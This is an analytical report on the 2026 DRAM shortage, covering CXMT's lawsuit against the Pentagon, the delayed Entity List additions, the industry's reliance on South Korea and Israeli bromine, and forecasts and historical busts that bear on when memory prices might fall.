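CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August to get off the Section 1260H list. The Pentagon had added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). In February, between those two decisions, the Pentagon briefly removed both CXMT and YMTC without explanation. The June revision added 65 entities to the previous year's list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Sen. Rick Scott Call on SEC to Restrict Capital Flows* (2026).

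Mark Shi, a lawyer in Shanghai, said CXMT's lawsuit against the Pentagon would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to make a company military-linked. American judges had recently shown they would examine the government's evidence in similar cases, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). Winning would help CXMT's reputation but would not stop the Commerce Department from putting the company on its own list.

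By 12 November, Commerce had still not added CXMT to the Entity List. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, reported that the United States had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The administration was delaying the listing of CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Akhter writes that CXMT's listing has already cleared review by the government departments involved, which suggests that the delay is political. The pause began around the time of a trade truce between the United States and China, and is probably meant mainly to preserve that truce.

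Also on 12 November, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology. Adding CXMT to the Entity List could help deny it the technology, but barring its chips from the market would require a separate measure.

### Dependence on South Korea

Samsung and SK hynix earned about two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung makes its DRAM in South Korea. SK hynix makes most of its DRAM there too, and much of the rest in Wuxi, China. Several of the main South Korean factories are within about 100 kilometres of the North Korean border.

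Micron is American but makes most of its memory in Asia, much of it in Taiwan. CSIS writes that Micron produces less than 2% of its supply in the United States and that federal support should raise this to 10% over the next decade. The 10% probably refers to the country's share of world output, since Micron aims to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States.

AI systems also depend on Taiwan for processors, so trouble in either Taiwan or South Korea could stop companies from building them. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy and stores only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas, according to the University of Navarra's article. A long interruption to shipping could therefore threaten chip production even without an attack on either place.

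A war that stopped South Korean production would cause a far worse shortage than the present one. Even a much smaller loss of output would raise prices steeply, and memory makers have little stock. The risk existed long before AI made memory scarce, but it is more serious now because no other maker has spare capacity to fill a gap.

### The bromine risk

Companies extract bromine, a chemical element, mainly from very salty water. South Korea gets 97.5% of its bromine imports from Israel, according to *The Bromine Chokepoint* (Camba, 2026), which War on the Rocks published on 14 April during an unstable ceasefire in the war with Iran.

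Chemical companies turn bromine into very pure hydrogen bromide gas, which memory makers use to carve transistor parts out of silicon. The gas has to remove the silicon without cutting through the insulating layer of oxide underneath, which can be as little as 2 nanometres thick. Hydrogen bromide removes silicon 100 times faster than oxide, compared with about 30 times faster for chlorine-based gases. If a machine runs long enough to remove an extra 30 nanometres of silicon, to be sure that none remains, hydrogen bromide takes off 0.3 nanometres of oxide, while chlorine takes off 1 nanometre, or half of a 2-nanometre layer.

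The Israeli company ICL extracts bromine from the Dead Sea and makes the gas at the same site. Iranian missiles had hit Dimona and Arad, two towns within 35 kilometres of the site. Camba argues that suppliers elsewhere have already promised their output to existing customers, and that building new purification plants would take years. If ICL's site closed, memory makers would probably save their gas for HBM and make less ordinary DRAM and flash.

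David Pan of the credit rating agency Moody's noticed the same risk as Camba. He named Israeli bromine and Qatari helium as materials the AI industry relies on, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026).

The 97.5% figure probably overstates the danger to memory makers. It covers all bromine, which also goes into products such as flame retardants, and Camba gives no figure for South Korea's purchases of the purified gas. Camba names Samsung as a customer of producers outside Israel, so at least one of the two Korean companies has another source. Camba does not say how much gas the factories keep in stock, which would determine how soon they had to cut production.

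Camba warns that war could disrupt the supply even without a direct hit, because it had raised insurance costs for ships calling at Israeli ports by up to $500,000 a voyage. But that is very little for an industry that sold more than $192.6 billion of DRAM in one quarter, and memory makers would pay it many times over to keep their factories running. Only physical damage, a long power cut or the closure of the ports would be likely to stop the supply.

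None of this seems to have reduced memory output by the autumn. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures showed DRAM shipments growing by about 4%. Bromine could therefore contribute to a future shortage, but it does not explain the present one.

### Memory for weapons

Guided weapons, radar and military communications contain DRAM and flash from the same factories that supply phones and data centres. The Pentagon began relying on commercial parts in the 1990s, and Camba writes that there is no separate supply of military memory. In *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, Tews (2026) argues that AI companies can outbid defence contractors for memory.

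Price alone is unlikely to be the problem. 16 GB of DRAM cost about $240 at Counterpoint's average for the third quarter of 2026. Even at ten times that price, the memory would add only about 0.2% to the cost of a $1 million missile.

Getting the right chip is a more serious problem. Defence contractors buy small quantities, so they are a low priority for memory makers when supply is short. They also use some designs for decades and need time to test any replacement, so the end of DDR4 production affects them much as it affects carmakers. The federal purchasing ban that starts in December 2027 will rule out Chinese substitutes in many cases.

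The American government can use the Defense Production Act to require companies in the United States to fill defence orders first. That gives it influence over Micron, but much less over factories in South Korea. Micron's planned American factories should also serve defence and aerospace customers, though most will open too late to help with this shortage.

Neither Camba nor Tews names a weapon that the shortage has delayed. The danger is plausible, but the public evidence does not show how large it is.

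### What to do about it

Most people in this debate want more memory factories in the United States and allied countries. They disagree mainly about Chinese chips and about how far governments should interfere in the market.

| Proposal | Who supports it | Likely effect on supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add CXMT to the Entity List | Akhter, Moolenaar and Whitesides | Slightly less DRAM worldwide |
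| Allow Chinese memory in some consumer devices | Apple | Little change at first, but more choice as CXMT grows |
| Build more factories in allied countries | Akhter, industry associations | Large, but mostly from 2028 |
| Reserve some existing output for consumer companies | Industry associations | Moves the shortage to other buyers |
| Hold a formal inquiry and review the aims of chip subsidies | Tews | None directly |
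| Stockpile bromine and build gas plants outside Israel | Camba | Protects existing production |

CSIS mostly describes other people's proposals and says experts want a fuller study of the costs and benefits of using Chinese chips. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron oppose both government intervention in prices or production and letting in Chinese competitors. They say intervention could distort the market, but it would also reduce their income.

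A government inquiry would cost little and could fill an important gap in information. It could ask defence contractors and makers of medical equipment which chips they lack and how long they have waited. The government could then help the buyers with the most urgent needs without taking control of the whole market.

Under Camba's plan, South Korean companies could immediately sign 12- to 18-month bromine contracts, which would be cheap. Building gas plants outside Israel would be expensive and take years, and would probably need public money. A reserve of purified gas would be more useful than one of raw bromine, because the factories cannot use bromine until someone has purified it.

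The main American measure so far is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing. Micron won more than $6 billion for factories in Idaho and New York. That is less than the $7.1 billion it invested in the quarter that ended in May 2026, so extra subsidies would probably do less for Micron now than faster permits.

In a letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Ro Khanna, their senior member, blames the Trump administration for making the problem worse. He cites reports that the Commerce Department interfered with grants to Samsung and SK hynix and that neither company had received all its money. But Samsung's $4.74 billion was for making processors and other logic chips in Texas, and SK hynix's $458 million was for an HBM plant in Indiana, which the senators describe as a packaging plant. Uncertainty about subsidies may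 discourage future investment, but paying these two grants on time would have done little to increase the supply of ordinary DRAM.

South Korea's government has focused on helping its own industry grow. It backed the 800 trillion won expansion by Samsung and SK hynix and presented their long-term supply agreements with American technology companies. More South Korean factories should eventually make memory easier to get, but will also make the world more dependent on South Korea.

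## When could the shortage end?

Most analysts expect DRAM prices to level off in 2027 and fall in 2028, while the companies that sell memory talk of shortages until 2030 or later. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end, because forecasts often mix up three events:

- **Prices rise more slowly.** This happened in the third quarter of 2026, when quarterly increases for conventional DRAM dropped from about 60% to 13–18%.
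- **Prices fall.** This had not happened to DRAM contract prices by early December 2026.
- **Supply meets demand.** Buyers can then get all the memory they want at the going price.

These events can come years apart. Han reported in October 2026 that price rises were slowing while supply for smaller buyers was getting worse. Goldman Sachs expects prices to fall in 2028 while supply is still 1.2% short of demand. Memory could also stay expensive after supply meets demand, if prices settle near their 2026 level.

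### The forecasts side by side

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November 2026 | Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells market research |
| 27 November 2026 | TrendForce | Conventional DRAM flat in late 2027; all DRAM falling from early 2028 | Sells price data to makers and buyers |
| 9 November 2026 | Morgan Stanley | New factories hurt makers' profits from 2028 | Advises investors |
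| 22 November 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Near balance in 2028, with conventional DRAM down 19% | Advises investors; rates Samsung and SK hynix "buy" |
| 26 November 2026 | GF Securities | Conventional DRAM halves in price in 2028 | Advises investors; favours the big three makers |
| 2 November 2026 | Team Group's chief executive | Worst until mid-2027; balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Owns memory that gains value |
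| November 2026 | Micron | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 | Makes memory |
| 28 October 2026 | SK hynix | Shortage lasts until 2030 | Makes memory |
| July 2026 | Adata's chairman | Another decade of shortage | Owns memory that gains value |

TrendForce's forecast comes from *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026), and the two American banks' forecasts come from *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026). SK hynix's forecast comes from *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026), and Adata's comes from *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026).

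The four latest dates all come from companies that sell memory. These companies benefit when customers expect scarcity until 2030, because those customers have good reason to order early, pay a deposit and sign a five-year contract. Memory makers know their customers' plans better than outsiders do, but customers inflate those plans in a shortage, so the makers' knowledge is less reliable than usual.

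SK hynix's investment plan is more cautious than its forecast. The company is building the frames of new factories sooner, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. This was its answer to the risk of oversupply, which it evidently takes seriously.

In July, investors were already considering a possible glut by 2028, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). By 23 November, Samsung's and SK hynix's shares had fallen to their lowest since the spring. *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026) reports Goldman's calculation that these share prices reflected expectations of no growth in cloud companies' spending in 2028 and of memory prices 40% below Goldman's own forecast. At those memory prices, conventional DRAM would cost roughly half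 as much as in 2027, which is close to GF's forecast.

### What the forecasts mean for prices in 2027

On 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Compounded, these increases would raise prices by 8–31% over the year.

A week later, TrendForce said prices might stay flat in the second half. If its figures for the first half still hold, the rise over the year would be 8–19%. GF Securities made a similar cut on 26 November, according to 金融界's *广发证券下修明年DRAM涨价幅度预测，但仍看多三大原厂* (2026). It lowered its forecast quarterly increases for 2027 from 10%, 7%, 5% and 3% to 6%, 3%, 0% and 0%, which reduces the rise over the year from 27% to 9%.

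Goldman's forecast of a 32% rise in 2027 seems to be for the average price over the whole year, compared with the 2026 average. On TrendForce's figures, prices rose so much during 2026 that the 2027 average would be about 27% higher even if prices stayed at their December level. Goldman therefore probably expects only small increases during 2027. The 19% fall it forecasts for 2028 would leave the average price about 7% above that of 2026, still more than three times the price in late 2025.

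HBM is likely to keep getting more expensive. TrendForce thinks its contract prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027, and puts HBM4 at $3–5.50 per gigabit that year, or $24–44 per gigabyte. GF assumes $29.60 per gigabyte, while Bernstein estimates $53, which is above TrendForce's range. If the shortage eased during 2027, most HBM buyers would not benefit much, because SK hynix has already settled its volumes and prices for the year and Samsung has sold its planned output at set prices.

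Goldman expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027. If prices rise by 70–140%, shipments would have to grow by about 40–95% to reach that figure.

Headlines could therefore report a steep rise in DRAM prices in 2027 while the price of PC memory barely changes. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% to $1.15 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). If output grows by about 20%, the average price per bit would be about 40% higher than in 2026. That increase would come from HBM's higher price and larger share of sales, and from rises in conventional DRAM prices that had already happened by the end of 2026.

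### How good have the forecasts been?

In late 2025, forecasters correctly expected memory prices to keep rising in 2026, but they badly underestimated how much.

| Subject | Forecast in late 2025 | Outcome or later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM output in 2026 | Up 16% (IDC) | Up a little over 20% (Micron, June 2026) |
| Server shipments in 2026 | Up about 4% (TrendForce) | Up 17% (TrendForce, July 2026) |
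| HBM contract prices in 2026 | Down from 2025 (TrendForce) | TrendForce later expected HBM3E prices to strengthen |
| Cost of the parts in a phone in 2026 | Up 5–7% "or even more" (TrendForce) | Memory for phones cost about 350% more by the third quarter |
| Phone shipments in 2026 | Down 0.9% (IDC) | Down 14.0% (IDC, December 2026) |

The server and HBM forecasts come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), and the reversal on HBM comes from I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

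Output apparently grew faster than IDC had expected, so the surprise came from demand. Analysts can predict supply fairly well for the years ahead because factories take so long to build, but cloud companies can change their orders within a few months, which makes demand harder to predict.

Even forecasts for the current quarter went out of date quickly. TrendForce first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. On 29 October, a month into the quarter, it raised this to 18–23%. By 27 November the forecast was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). In the next quarter, prices exceeded even the highest scenario TechInsights had modelled, the "AI Stretch Case", according to its *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026).

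Forecasters were still catching up with the market in summer 2026. In July, UBS doubled its DRAM price forecast and expected memory revenue of $992 billion for the year (Zafar, 2026). In late August, Gartner (2026) forecast only $837 billion. TrendForce's November figures imply about $1 trillion, so UBS looks much closer, although the firms may count revenue differently.

Analysts have since started to cut their forecasts. On 30 July, TrendForce still expected prices to keep rising through 2027. After a year of raising their forecasts by too little, analysts could now be cutting them too slowly, in which case prices would fall before 2028.

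### How the shortage could end early

A slowdown in AI spending is the most likely way for the shortage to end early, and spending would not have to fall. Suppose data centres take 51 of every 100 units of DRAM and total output grows by 20% in a year. If data centres buy only as much as the year before, other buyers have to take 69 units instead of 49. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price would have to fall by half. Memory makers could soften the fall by cutting output.

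Companies are increasingly borrowing to fund that growth. In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to the risks in the global financial system. Higher interest rates or nervous lenders could force companies to delay data centres even if their customers still wanted more AI.

Neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, are especially exposed. TrendForce says suppliers and buyers are reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 partly because Nvidia may change how it helps finance these companies, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). TrendForce also cites possible changes in American policy on data centres after the midterm elections, and new American rules that limit advanced AI chips for data centres serving Chinese companies.

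TrendForce's pessimistic scenario combines several of these risks. Neoclouds invest less or merge, Washington tightens export controls further, and server makers cut their memory orders. Companies throughout the supply chain then use up their stocks instead of buying. In this scenario, contract prices for conventional DRAM start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

A mild slowdown can become a steep fall in orders when buyers draw down their stockpiles. If buyers use up an extra month's worth of memory over six months, their purchases drop by a sixth during that time, even though they use as much memory as before. Some customers would also cancel duplicate orders. SK hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply, but that demand could then shrink very quickly.

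Chinese cloud companies have already cut their server DRAM orders for 2027. GF estimates the cut at about 1% of world DRAM demand and expects American companies to buy the chips instead. A cut of that size would not end the shortage as long as other buyers are waiting for the chips.

Long-term agreements would slow a collapse in prices but probably not prevent one. Goldman estimates that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below its forecast before customers had a strong financial reason to break their contracts. Micron has signed 26 agreements with $32 billion of prepayments and other financial commitments, which is less than the roughly $40 billion of DRAM it sold in the third quarter of 2026.

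Large savings in memory use could also end the shortage, though so far companies have used such savings to build more AI systems. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that some HBM customers want to switch from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of 8. If the chips in the shorter stacks hold 32 Gb each instead of 24 Gb, a stack holds 32 GB instead of 36 GB but uses a third fewer chips. SK hynix says customers want to switch so they can get more stacks from a limited supply, so the change will lower total demand only after they can get as many stacks as they want.

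### What happened after earlier booms

In both of the last two busts, the contract price of the benchmark 8 Gb DDR4 chip fell by about two-thirds.

| | 2018–2019 | 2021–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest contract price | $8.19 (September 2018) | $4.10 (third quarter of 2021) |
| Lowest contract price | $2.81 (late 2019) | $1.30 (late summer 2023) |
| Fall in price | 66% | 68% |
| Quarterly DRAM revenue, peak to low | $28.0 billion to $14.8 billion | $26.6 billion to $9.7 billion |
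| SK hynix's operating result in the worst year | Profit of 2.7 trillion won | Loss of 7.7 trillion won |

The 2018–2019 bust is the closer parallel. Cloud companies had bought heavily during the boom, then paused to use up their stocks just as new production arrived. Prices fell by two-thirds in little more than a year, even though the companies kept building data centres. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School has warned that memory booms always end once new supply arrives, according to Herbst.

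A fall of two-thirds from the October 2026 price of $27.50 would leave the same chip at about $9, still above its 2018 peak. But the 2018–2019 bust reversed the entire preceding rise from the chip's June 2016 price of $2.90. A similar reversal now, to the March 2025 price of $1.35, would require a 95% fall. DDR4 is a poor guide to the size of the next bust, but the comparison shows how much further prices could fall than in earlier busts.

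GF's scenarios for 2028 are milder. It assumes that conventional DRAM costs $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and then falls to $12, $8 or $4, with $8 as the main forecast. GF calls $4 "pre-AI pricing". TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* presents this scenario, the worst for memory makers, as the best for shoppers. At $8, DRAM would still cost more than twice Counterpoint's average for the third quarter of 2025.

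Makers would still sell above cost in all of these scenarios, unlike in the bust of 2023, when they sold at a loss. GF expects a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 60% even at $4 per gigabyte. That implies a production cost of about $1.60 per gigabyte, so prices would have to fall by 90% from the 2027 level before makers lost money on each chip. This leaves a lot of room for a price war if one maker tries to take customers from the others.

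Goldman also tested what would happen if prices fell as much as in the worst recent downturns. In that case, Samsung's 2028 operating profit would be 54% below Goldman's main forecast, but its operating margin would still be 35%. The next bust could therefore make memory much cheaper without putting the big three in financial danger.

### What could prolong it

AI spending could again grow faster than analysts expect. SK hynix forecasts that cloud companies' capital spending will rise by more than 60% in 2027, compared with TrendForce's August forecast of 50%. It also says the electrical capacity these companies have secured has more than doubled in a year. More power and more processors would remove two of the other limits on data centres and leave memory as the main one. If Chinese companies could buy more AI chips, they would probably restore the memory orders they have cut.

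New factories may also add less supply than their size suggests as HBM takes up more of their wafers, as SK hynix told investors. If demand weakens, the makers could leave cleanrooms empty or cut production. GF thinks such cuts could help hold prices at the floors in long-term agreements. The big three control so much of the output that holding back supply could keep memory expensive for a while after the physical shortage ends.

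CXMT's growth makes that strategy riskier. Goldman expects the company's output to grow by 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. If CXMT makes a tenth of the world's DRAM in 2026, that growth alone would add about 8% to the world's 2026 output by 2028. Goldman expects the shortage to ease in 2028, partly because of Chinese supply, which it considers a main reason. Tighter American controls on CXMT's equipment would slow this growth and could delay the fall in prices.

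### The first signs of a turn

Spot prices usually fall before contract prices do. In 2018, they had been falling for months when contract prices began to drop in October. The 30–50% premium that Team Group pays on the spot market should therefore shrink before contract prices fall. A spot price that stays below the contract price for weeks would be a strong sign that contract prices will follow, but a brief dip may only mean that a few traders need cash.

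Memory makers' inventories are a better indicator of whether chips are becoming easier to get. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron report the value of their inventories every quarter. If it rose for two quarters in a row while sales volumes stagnated, that would suggest customers had begun to refuse deliveries. Shorter delivery times for module makers would also suggest that the shortage is easing, because memory makers supply those companies last.

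Cloud companies' spending plans are the earliest sign of a change in demand. Their results in early 2027 will show whether they still plan to raise spending as fast as memory makers expect. Orders outside long-term agreements matter most because customers can cut them without paying a penalty. If another cut like the Chinese one leaves memory makers with chips they can't sell, the shortage is close to ending.

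Consumer memory may get cheaper well before server memory does. GF expects pressure on DDR4 prices in particular, and buyers of consumer DRAM were already using up their stocks in November instead of buying more. The widely quoted price of the 8 Gb DDR4 chip could therefore fall while DDR5 for servers stays scarce.
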